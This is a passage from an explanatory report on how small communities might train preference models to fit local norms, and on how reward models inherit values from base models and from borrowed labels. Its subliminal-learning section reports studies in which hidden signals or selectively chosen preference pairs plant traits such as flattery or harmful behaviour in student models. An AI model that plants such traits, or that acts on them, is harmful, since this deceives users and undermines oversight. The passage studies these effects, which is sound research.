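None of these four studies tested the full process, in which community members label answers, receive a model built from their labels, and judge whether it behaves as they want. Two experiments cover part of it.

Afzali and colleagues tested their method on four Reddit forums, for academics, bakers, engineers and philosophers. The labels came from each forum's votes on replies, so each annotator learned from the group that the model was meant to please. Averaged over the four forums and two model sizes, the confidence-weighted models beat the same models before preference tuning on 56.6% of prompts, compared with 53.9% for models trained on the forum's own labels. A reward model trained to predict Reddit votes judged the results, which the members never saw. All four groups write in English.

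Galatolo and Beloucif tested a closer case on PRISM. They selected participants listed as aged 18 to 24 and from Africa, trained a probe on 500 of those participants' labels, and used it to label all of PRISM's roughly 27,000 pairs. They then tuned two models on the probe's labels and compared them with models trained directly on all of the subgroup's own labels. Because a model judge would have brought in another population's preferences, they used a small model that converts sentences into numbers to measure how similar each model's answers were to answers in the subgroup's held-out data.

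The probe's models did better in six of the eight comparisons in the published table, although the text gives the number as seven. The largest gain was 0.058, or 29%, which implies that similarity rose from about 0.20 to 0.26 on a scale where 1 means identical. The probe's models had also trained on many more pairs than the other models. The probe was not compared with random labels or with a probe trained on another group's choices. Either comparison could have shown whether the gain came from these young people's preferences or simply from more training.

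People across a continent also don't share one set of norms, and similarity of wording is a crude measure of approval. The two answers to the Hausa mother match on the milk but differ in how they treat the grandmother. Such a measure would probably rate them as similar, even though the families would consider them quite different.

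## Values that come with the base model

Developers build a reward model on a language model that a company has already trained, so the reward model inherits what the language model has learned. If it inherits a lean towards certain values, the Hausa group's 500 labels must overcome that lean as well as teach the group's norms.

The studies of small annotators mostly varied the labels. A team based mainly at the University of Oxford instead kept the labels fixed and changed the base model, but it used generic preference data rather than one community's labels.

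### "Love" and "freedom"

A reward model can score any answer, so researchers can test every possible answer if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Gemma.

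The same developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to versions of "love", while the one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest.

Across all ten models, the evidence was weaker. The base model alone explained about a quarter of the variation in how similarly the models ranked tokens. But models that rank close together on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, also tend to score tokens alike. Once Christian and colleagues controlled for leaderboard position, the base model explained little more of the variation, and its effect was not statistically significant.

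*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a more targeted test by most of the same team. They again used ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, but scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. The first covers agency, or individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, or relationships with others (love, family, friendship). The second covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The test used 263 words from the first and 2,040 from the second.

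The team scored each word as an answer to 54 differently worded prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. One prompt was "What, in a single word, is the best thing in the world?" Reward models score on different scales, so the team compared the words' ranks instead of their raw scores.

When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When prompted for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences had a Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, and researchers conventionally call a value near 0.5 medium. If the ranks followed bell curves, a *d* of 0.4 would mean that a random rank from the higher group is above a random rank from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if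 there were no difference.

Both model families had more communion words (like "love") than agency words (like "freedom") among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the difference was larger for Gemma. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The results from the second dictionary were less clear. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. When asked for the worst thing, only the difference in care clearly reversed. Llama-based models still ranked authority words higher, and Gemma-based models still ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher. These three differences are doubtful evidence about values, because the models may simply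 favour those words whichever question they get.

The ten-model comparison can't fully separate the effect of model family from that of size, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while all the Llama-based ones had between 3 and 8 billion. The case for inheritance therefore depends more on the team's other experiments.

The two answers about the baby's water differ roughly in whether they emphasise agency or communion. A Llama-based annotator might initially favour B, which stresses the mother's own decision, and a Gemma-based one might favour A. Nobody has tested this, and a preference for the word "freedom" may not carry over to a paragraph of health advice.

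### The difference before preference training

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should also appear in the language models they were built from. Christian and colleagues took 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists and measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each one as an answer to the same 54 prompts. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, and so did the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

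Building the annotator from a pretrained model, as Galatolo and Beloucif's PRISM result suggested, would therefore not remove a lean the model already has.

The team also used a measure that compares two language models directly. It takes the formula that Rafailov and colleagues use to get from a reference model and a set of scores to the best tuned model, and runs it backwards. Given any two models, a researcher can treat the first as the reference and the second as the tuned result, and solve for the scores that would turn one into the other:

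$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two models' probabilities for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The term *c*(*x*) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. This is the implicit reward that Tao and Li used to label pairs, except that the two models need not be versions of each other. For Gemma and Llama, the formula gives the preferences that training would have had to instil to turn Gemma into Llama, although no such training took place.

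In practice, the plain log-ratio gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever write. Suppose the first model gives "Freedom" a probability of 2% and the second gives it 40%. The log-ratio is ln 20, or 3.0. If a fragment of computer code goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log-ratio is ln 1,000, or 6.9, although no user would ever see either model produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, *p* for the first model and *q* for the second:

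$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p+q}{2}\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

"Freedom" now scores 0.63 and the code fragment almost exactly zero.

For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the team scored all 85,517 tokens shared by the vocabularies of Gemma 2 2B (the first model) and Llama 3.2 3B (the second). "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50, and "love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. The search did not use the dictionaries, so the researchers had not built the contrast into it. The rest of the list fits the contrast less clearly. "Friend", which sounds like communion, ranked sixth, on Llama's side, and several high-scoring tokens were pieces of words, such as "Un" and "Lib".

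The team repeated the comparison for three sizes of Gemma 2 and seven Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations, and the gap generally grew with model size. The measure may account for part of that growth, because it gives more weight to words that a model is very likely to write, and larger models may concentrate their probability on fewer words.

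### How much preference data closes the gap

Christian and colleagues tested how far preference training removes the difference by training their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same data and settings for both models in each pair. The data came from two public collections of preference pairs, Skywork and Unified Feedback, and they saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps.

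When the models were trained on Skywork's roughly 77,000 pairs, the gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed during training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but the gap remained.

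The team varied the amount of Unified Feedback data from about 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and the gap shrank as the data increased. They concluded that offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The table compares the main results with the Hausa group's budget.

| Preference pairs | Base models compared | Gap after training | Multiple of 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
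| 77,000 | Llama and Gemma | Narrower but still open | 154 |
| 106,000 | Llama and Gemma | Mostly closed | 212 |
| 106,000 | Qwen and either of the others | Still open | 212 |
| More than 630,000 | Llama and Gemma, with a different training method | Wide | More than 1,200 |

The Qwen result comes from a smaller, exploratory experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B. The reward model built on it leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. On Skywork's data the gap did not narrow and may have widened.

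The two reward models in the last row come from the developer of the original "love" and "freedom" pair. The developer trains with a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that preserves the base model's ability to write text. This could easily preserve the base model's leanings too, so the results in this row may reflect the method more than the amount of data.

The figure of 100,000 is also approximate. The 77,000 and 106,000 pairs came from different collections, although Christian and colleagues found that the source made little difference. They measured the gap with a single prompt and used fixed random seeds, so the results do not show how much the gap would vary between runs. They also trained with low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters and keeping the original ones fixed. Training every parameter might move a model further from its starting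 point.

### What 500 targeted labels could do

The group's 500 labels seem far too few to close the gap, though the comparison is only suggestive because the labels in these experiments were generic. Even the first saved copy in the Skywork run had trained on 16,000 pairs, 32 times as many as the group has, and the gap was still near its widest.

Skywork and Unified Feedback cover all kinds of requests, and their labels mostly reward better answers. Such labels carry little information about values, as Bhatia and colleagues found with two other standard datasets. If one Skywork pair in 200 involved a choice between independence and family ties, the 77,000 pairs would contain 385 labels on that question, and those might not all favour the same side. The Hausa group could use all 500 of its labels on such pairs.

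Fine-tuning can quickly change a model's answers to a narrow kind of question. Christian and colleagues needed a model with a known difference in values to check their comparison of language models, so they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the best thing with one of ten authority words, including "tradition", "obedience" and "duty". After 50 passes through 360 examples, the model gave one of the ten words in response to all nine held-out test prompts.

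Those 360 examples, fewer than the group's 500 labels, were enough to override the base model's usual answer. However, the examples were answers to imitate, not preference labels, and the test prompts were rewordings of the training questions. The experiment does not show whether the model would have valued tradition when advising a mother.

Bhatia and colleagues tested preference labels aimed at values, using synthetic pairs. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. The team trained one model with the supporting answers marked as better and another with the labels reversed. This is close to the reversal test for the Hausa group, applied to the target model.

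The outcome depended on the views the model started with and on the algorithm. DPO strongly amplified a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's support for immigration, which was already common in its answers. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, which had been rare in its answers. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model using a reward model's scores, changed the probability of support by no more than 0.02 in either direction.

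So labels that target a value can change it with far fewer than 100,000 pairs, but they work better when they reinforce what the model already does. The 9,453 pairs are still 19 times what the group can afford. The answers in those pairs also took openly opposite sides, unlike the two answers about the baby's water.

### From the annotator to the target model

None of this shows that a bias in a small annotator would reach a larger model trained on its labels. Christian and colleagues examined the reward models' scores but did not train a language model on them.

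In theory, even a small bias could matter. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, a 69% preference for answer A turned a target model that strongly favoured B into one that favoured A by 55 to 1. If the annotator's inherited lean makes it choose answers like A in only 60% of such cases, the gap in scores falls from 0.8 to about 0.4, and the finished model is about equally likely to write either answer. That is a change of only nine labels in every hundred such cases, which the group could easily miss in a general check of the annotator's accuracy. Real training seldom reaches this theoretical optimum, so the effect could be smaller.

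In the closest experiments, researchers gave the judge an artificial preference. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that such a preference could pass through the judge's scores to the model in training, but the effect was small, appeared in only 17 of 48 set-ups, and was not detectable when the judge came from a different model family. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found a similar but inconsistent effect from preference labels alone. Neither study tested a preference that the judge had acquired in pretraining.

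The target model also has a base model. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of a base model's influence survives preference training. The researchers gave models short scenes in which, for example, someone asks for an opinion on a cake that the speaker would rate one star out of five. The model chose among eight remarks, ranging from blunt to evasive. Using a formula that psychologists had developed to explain human politeness, the researchers estimated from these choices how much weight the model gave to being informative, to being kind, and to how the speaker would come across.

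The team trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using both DPO and PPO, for a total of eight combinations. As expected, both models put more weight on information after training on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, than after training on HH-RLHF. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did with every dataset and algorithm. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and on most measures the two models did not converge afterwards.

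The one exception was the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, which the formula also estimates. PPO brought this balance to a similar level in all four of its combinations. A single reward model built on Llama 3 scored every answer in those runs, which may have made the models more alike, but this design cannot separate the reward model's effect from PPO's.

Murthy and colleagues studied one kind of social situation and trained on the preference data for only one pass, so longer training might have brought the models closer. They also first fine-tuned both models on the same chosen answers, which may have hidden some of the original difference. Still, Christian and colleagues used different tasks and different kinds of model, and in both studies preference data shifted a model's values without erasing the ones it started with.

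### Whether frontier labs share one set of values

The labs' models differ on agency and communion, although people who worry that small models copy "the values of frontier labs" assume that those models have values in common. The differences don't follow national lines. The reward model built on Qwen, from a Chinese company, leaned furthest towards communion, followed by those built on Gemma and then Llama, both from American companies. There is no evidence that any of the companies intended this. The difference between Gemma and Llama was already present after pretraining and may simply reflect the text that each company used.

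Models also differ in their political judgments. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. The ratings differed between models from Western, Chinese, Russian and Arab organizations, and also between models from American companies. Google's Gemini, for instance, was among the models most favourable to figures associated with progressive causes. Individual models also tended to favour different figures in Arabic than in English, so a model's values in English may not match its values in Hausa, which the study did not include.

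Christian and colleagues also compared their ten reward models with a website where over 12,000 people had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the website's users agreed about 65% of the time. Part of that gap may exist because the users also saw pictures and are not a representative sample. But one difference shared by the models is troubling whatever its cause. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the models' average rank was about 6,591st. The team suspects that training meant to make models harmless caused this, because the names of minority groups appear often in the rejected examples.

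Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, studied seven older open reward models and found that how closely their scores matched people's opinions depended mostly on the model. Yet the models largely agreed on which American demographic groups they matched best and worst, with a rank correlation of 0.67, and instructions to favour a particular group did not overcome the bias. Some of this agreement could come from the method, which turns scores into a distribution of opinions. A model that scores all the options about equally will seem closest to whichever groups are most evenly divided.

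In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put survey-style questions to 106 models and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Most models were further from the closest national population than any two national populations were from each other. Proprietary models clustered most tightly, while smaller open models were more scattered and overlapped slightly with the human range. Many models' answers also varied less than those of any country's people, but this finding is weaker than the one about distance, because one person answering the same survey repeatedly would also vary less than a whole country.

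The labs' models therefore differ from one another, but they also share tendencies that many of their users do not. A community that chooses among Llama, Gemma and Qwen is partly choosing values, but it will get the tendencies common to all three whichever it picks.

A community could still use the differences. The Hausa group could train one annotator from Gemma and another from Llama with the same labels, then ask its members to judge the pairs on which the two disagree. That would focus scarce human labels on pairs where a supplier's influence is visible. It would miss pairs on which both annotators make the same mistake, so members would also need to judge a random sample of the pairs on which the two agree.

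## Labels and judgements borrowed from larger models

A community can inherit a large model's preferences without building on that model, by training on labels the model has already made. Public datasets contain hundreds of thousands of such labels, and translating them costs far less than collecting new ones.

Suppose the Hausa group downloads 20,000 English pairs that GPT-4 labelled and uses a program to translate them into Hausa. In one pair, a young man asks what to do about a father who objects to his choice of career. The first answer suggests asking an uncle to speak to the father, and the second says the choice is the young man's alone. GPT-4 marked the second as better, and the translated pair keeps that label. No Hausa speaker has compared the two answers, but in the training file the pair looks just like one that the group's own health workers labelled.

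### Where the labels came from

UltraFeedback is a common source of borrowed labels. Its prompts come from existing public datasets, and GPT-4 rated answers to them from a range of models. Developers used it for the preference training of Tülu 2 and Zephyr, two of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues examined. Developers have since translated the dataset into other languages and kept GPT-4's ratings.

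Dicta-LM 3.0, a family of open-weight Hebrew models from February 2026, was trained on a large amount of local text and on borrowed preference data. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team further trained base models from Mistral, NVIDIA and Alibaba on about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew, including parliamentary transcripts and books the team had scanned. For preference training, the team started from nearly 300,000 pairs of answers that the Allen Institute for AI had assembled for its Tülu 3 models, using GPT-4o to rate the answers. The team sampled 150,000 of the English pairs and translated them with its own 24-billion-parameter base model.

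The team also used GPT-4o directly, as a judge for 15% of the final dataset. A Dicta model wrote a new answer, and GPT-4o decided whether it was better than the original preferred one. Shmidman and colleagues describe no step in which Hebrew speakers chose between answers. However, only the models that answer without reasoning first trained on the full preference dataset. The versions that reason before answering trained briefly on two small sets of pairs, which taught them their own name and which language to reply in.

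*AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, April 2026) describes a language tutor for ten African languages, including Hausa. The project began with about 195,000 dictionary entries, which native speakers checked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used these entries to write lessons and the preferred answer in every preference pair, while small Llama and Gemma models wrote the rejected answers. Each answer's label therefore depends on which model wrote it, and nobody had to compare the two answers. Native speakers reviewed 100 samples of the generated text in each language.

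That shortcut makes sense for a language tutor, because a very small model's explanation of a Hausa word will often be wrong. Fine-tuning followed by DPO improved the tutors' scores by 1.8% to 15.5%, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. But if the Hausa group built its health assistant the same way, Gemini's answers would set the standard for good advice to a mother.

Cohere's work on its Aya models is an older example. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cohere used its own models for almost every step. The team translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages. For each prompt, Cohere's Command model wrote an answer in English, which a translation program then put into the other languages, and the newer Command R+ wrote an answer directly in each language. Cohere's reward model ranked the two answers. GPT-4 Turbo only judged the finished models,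 though some later accounts of multilingual training assume that GPT-4 scored the data.

The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. Most of the labels therefore trained the model to avoid sounding like a translation, which speakers of those languages would presumably want too. The effect of a label depends on how the two answers differ, not just on whose model made the label.

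### Preference leakage

A model is also a poor judge of other models trained on its data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the name for this bias, in which a judge favours a "student" model because the student trained on data from the judge or a related model.

One experiment tested whether large models favour smaller models trained on their answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B were then fine-tuned on each set of answers, starting from pretrained versions so that they had not already learned from another company's assistant. The fine-tuned models answered questions from two English benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models judged them against one another.

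Li and colleagues' score compares how well a student does with its own teacher as the judge and with the other student's teacher as the judge. If *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons that student *i* wins when teacher *j* judges, then:

$$\text{leakage}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar{W}_{ij}}{\bar{W}_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar{W}_{ji}}{\bar{W}_{ji}}\right), \qquad \bar{W}_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

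Suppose each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges. The average is 50%. The win rate with its own teacher is 20% higher than that average, so the leakage score is 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. A score of 23.6% would result if each student won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did. For Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama they were close to zero. Either those two judges were fair to each other's students or they had similar preferences. We can't tell which from the score, because it only measures biases that differ between the judges.

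The team then used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini to test three kinds of relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

| Relationship | Set-up | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The judge wrote the data | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | A student of the judge wrote the data, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance | A student of the judge wrote the data, using different prompts | 22.3% |
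| Same family | The judge is from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o's data | 8.9% |
| Same family | The judge is from an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o's data | 2.8% |

The inheritance results matter most for communities that build on other people's datasets. A second-generation student was not trained on the judge's own answers, but the judge favoured it almost as strongly as it did a direct student. A group that downloads answers from a small open model could therefore be training on the style of the larger model that the small one learned from, without knowing it.

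Style seems to account for much of the effect. The judges recognized their students' answers no better than chance, but a small classifier trained to do this matched answers to the right student 82.4% of the time. In a separate test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style. The score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on questions without a single right answer, such as writing tasks. It was highest for the smallest students, which are the models a group with little money is most likely to train.

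Borrowed labels leaked much less than borrowed answers. In one test, the team fine-tuned the students on human-written answers, then ran DPO on pairs that GPT-4o or Gemini had labelled. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for fine-tuning on those models' answers. If the Hausa group has to borrow from a larger model, it will probably take on less of that model's style by having it choose between answers than by having it write them.

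The evaluation of Dicta-LM illustrates the danger in measurement. Shmidman and colleagues had GPT-4o compare their models' Hebrew summaries with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Their 24-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 56.9 (50 would be a draw). But much of that model's fine-tuning data came from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-4o. If the same-family effect is about as large in Hebrew as in Li and colleagues' tests, it could explain part of the lead. It would not affect the team's trivia and grammar tests, which have fixed answers.

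Using a judge from an unrelated company reduces this problem. For example, GPT-5.2 judged the AfriLangTutor models that had learned from Gemini. But its judgements do not show whether Hausa speakers would agree with either company.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait that, unlike style, has no visible connection to the training data. They called this subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "cat" more often than it had before. The effect was reliable in several OpenAI models and less consistent in open ones.

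*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes subliminal learning to the fine-tuning technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Christian and colleagues also used. LoRA's rank sets how many parameters it adds to the model. In the experiments, the effect was strongest at an intermediate rank, weakened at low and high ranks, and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

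Subliminal learning also depended on small details of the prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's usual standing instruction, which begins "You are Qwen", included. At the best rank, Qwen then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instruction was present and 12.9% when it was absent, compared with 8.9% before training. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way for traits to spread.

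The explanation is still disputed. The LessWrong forum post *subliminal learning happens at every rank…* argues that the role of rank is more complicated. In one of its experiments, which used DPO on ordinary preference pairs chosen to carry a trait, the effect grew with rank instead of fading.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, looked for traits in the student that were close to the teacher's. When the teacher's favourite colour was emerald, training the student on numbers the teacher generated could raise its probability of saying "green" more than that of "emerald". Across 900 tests with 30 possible traits in each, the teacher's own trait gained most in 222, or about 25%. Chance alone would give about 3%, so the transfer is real but imprecise. Someone who checks a student only for the exact trait they fear could miss a closely related one.

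In all these number experiments, the teacher wrote the text that the student learned from. A preference label contains much less information, and Magistrali and colleagues, like Kim and Choi, found that traits passed only weakly and inconsistently through a judge's labels or scores. An effect of 0.035 on Kim and Choi's scale, which is within the range they found, changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer from a judge of another model family. They explain that such a judge does show its trait in its scores, but it favours different answers, and rewarding those answers doesn't push the student towards the trait.

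GPT-4o supplied preferences to Dicta-LM, whose base models come from other companies, so this hidden channel probably had little effect. AfriLangTutor is a less clear case because Belay and colleagues built one version on Meta's Llama 3 8B and the other on Gemma 3 12B, which, like Gemini, comes from Google. The two Google models may be similar enough for a hidden trait to pass between them, though none of these experiments tested that pair. The risk would be greater for the Hausa group if it labelled the pairs with the same Qwen model that it trained on them.

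Selecting existing pairs appears to be a more robust route. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applies a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues' *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026). It gives each pair a weight:

$$w = \big[\ln p(y_w \mid x, s) - \ln p(y_l \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\ln p(y_w \mid x) - \ln p(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here *s* is an instruction describing a trait, such as flattering the user, and *p* is the probability that a teacher model gives to the chosen answer *y_w* or the rejected answer *y_l*. Suppose the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers are −50 and −48 without the instruction, and −49 and −51 with it. The chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's goes from −2 to 2, so the weight is 4. The instruction makes the chosen answer much more likely relative to the rejected one, even if neither answer contains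 obvious flattery.

The researchers scored 740,000 public preference pairs in this way and kept 25,000, without changing any labels. When they selected pairs for flattery, DPO on those pairs increased flattery more than DPO on a random subset did, and the same was true when they selected for harmful behaviour. Unlike the trait in the number experiments, the selected trait carried over to different student models. The researchers chose the pairs deliberately to produce a trait, so this isn't evidence that ordinary filtering does the same. But a group using a public dataset needs to know who picked the pairs as well as who labelled them.

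Training on a larger model's answers is closer to the original subliminal learning experiment than training on its labels or judgements. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for tigers paraphrased the Alpaca instruction set. It was instructed to preserve the meaning, but Llama 3.1 8B still picked up the preference from the paraphrases. A model that rewrites or translates training data may therefore pass on its own preferences, at least when the student is the same model.

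For the norms in this example, hidden signals are a smaller worry than the judge's explicit labels. If a judge model marks answers as better when they tell a young man to decide for himself, a model trained on those labels can learn the same preference. This doesn't require a shared base model or unusual training settings.

### What English preference training did for other users

Ryan and colleagues found in 2024 that training chat models mostly on English can help other users while favouring Americans. In one test, the models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English gave hints about it. Before alignment, their accuracy was about 5% to 8%, with little difference between dialects. Afterwards, the gap between dialects was as large as 17.1 percentage points.

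Accuracy rose even for the speakers who fell behind. In one Mistral model, supervised fine-tuning raised it by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Most of the gap appeared at that stage, and preference tuning changed much less.

The results for other languages were better than the developers' focus on English would suggest. On a reading test in nine languages, alignment improved most scores and never lowered one significantly. On a second test, in which models had to find the answer to a question in a short passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Ryan and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning examples. About 13% of Tülu's were in languages other than English, apparently by accident, whereas Zephyr's were 99.9% English. Every model got worse in Bengali,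 which had just 71 examples in Tülu's data.

Opinions shifted more clearly. Before alignment, Llama 2's survey answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, but the chat version's answers were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Agreement with Germany and Australia, relative to the United States, did not change significantly. Labels borrowed from larger models can't fully explain the shift, because Llama 2's chat version learned from human labels.

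A judge's bias can fail to reach the model it helps train. In their last experiment, Ryan and colleagues posed 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, to the reward model used to train Starling. On average, it rated the United States above 99.4% of other countries, and its ranking of the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll had a 0.93 correlation with Americans' opinions of them. But the Starling language model's ranking stayed close to its base model's. They think the reward model's bias had no effect because the training prompts seldom raised the subject.

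If that is right, a borrowed judge's preferences matter most on the topics the training prompts cover. The Hausa model would learn very little about grandmothers from ten thousand translated pairs about arithmetic and code.

### Clarity, accuracy and local norms

A developer could reasonably reply that most borrowed data teaches things any community would want, such as answering the question and getting the facts right. Bhatia and colleagues support this with their finding that the two answers in standard preference pairs usually express nearly the same values. The gains from Aya's preference training also support it. Across 23 languages, Dang and colleagues' best model won 54.4% of comparisons with the version without preference training, and some of the rest were ties. English preference data alone helped somewhat in other languages, and spreading the same number of prompts over English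 and four more languages helped further, even in the 18 languages left out of training.

These gains do not settle the question about norms. The test questions came from a set whose makers deliberately avoided prompts with cultural or geographic references, so it covers the topics on which communities are least likely to disagree. Dang and colleagues sensibly used one company's model for training and another's for judging, but models from different companies can share preferences. In a separate check, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with Cohere's reward model on 87.3% of answer pairs, so the evaluation rewarded much the same qualities as the training did.

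Clarity is also hard to separate from manner. One reply tells the mother that she owes nobody an explanation. A judge could rate it as clearer because it is direct, but a Hausa-speaking grandmother might find that directness rude.

The group could use borrowed labels where the two answers differ in accuracy and its own where they differ in norms. If it simply combined the two sets, the borrowed labels could outnumber its own on questions of norms. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 translated pairs involve a choice between independence and family ties, and GPT-4 favoured independence in 300 of them. If 100 of the group's own 500 labels concern the same choice and all favour family ties, the combined data contains 300 labels for independence and 200 for family ties. Removing the 400 borrowed pairs would leave only the group's 100 labels on the subject, with 19,600 borrowed pairs still available to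 teach the model to write well. Someone who knows the local norms would need to find those 400 pairs, because a filter that searches for words like "father" would miss many of them.

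## Answers that annotators are never offered

Local annotators can only rank the answers they are shown. If community members want something that none of those answers contains, their honest choices record only which answer they find least bad.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular reply about how healing takes time. If the model that writes the candidate answers almost never produces the religious reply, annotators will rarely compare the two, and a devout community's labels may look much like a secular community's.

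The same could happen with the baby's water. Suppose many of the Hausa families would prefer a third answer, C, which gives the same medical advice but opens with a prayer for the child. The labeller sees only A and B and picks A. That label gives information about the difference between A's and B's scores, but none about C. A reward model would still score C if given it, but the score would depend on the base model's existing tendencies and on whatever C has in common with answers the members did label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the source of the rejected answers determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

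### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Zhang and colleagues wanted to test value differences broad enough that any good preference dataset should capture them, so they chose two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason and individual autonomy). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as environmental protection, gender equality and a say in public decisions). The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on these two dimensions.

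The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother. Every prompt came with four short answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer, and the researchers chose the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

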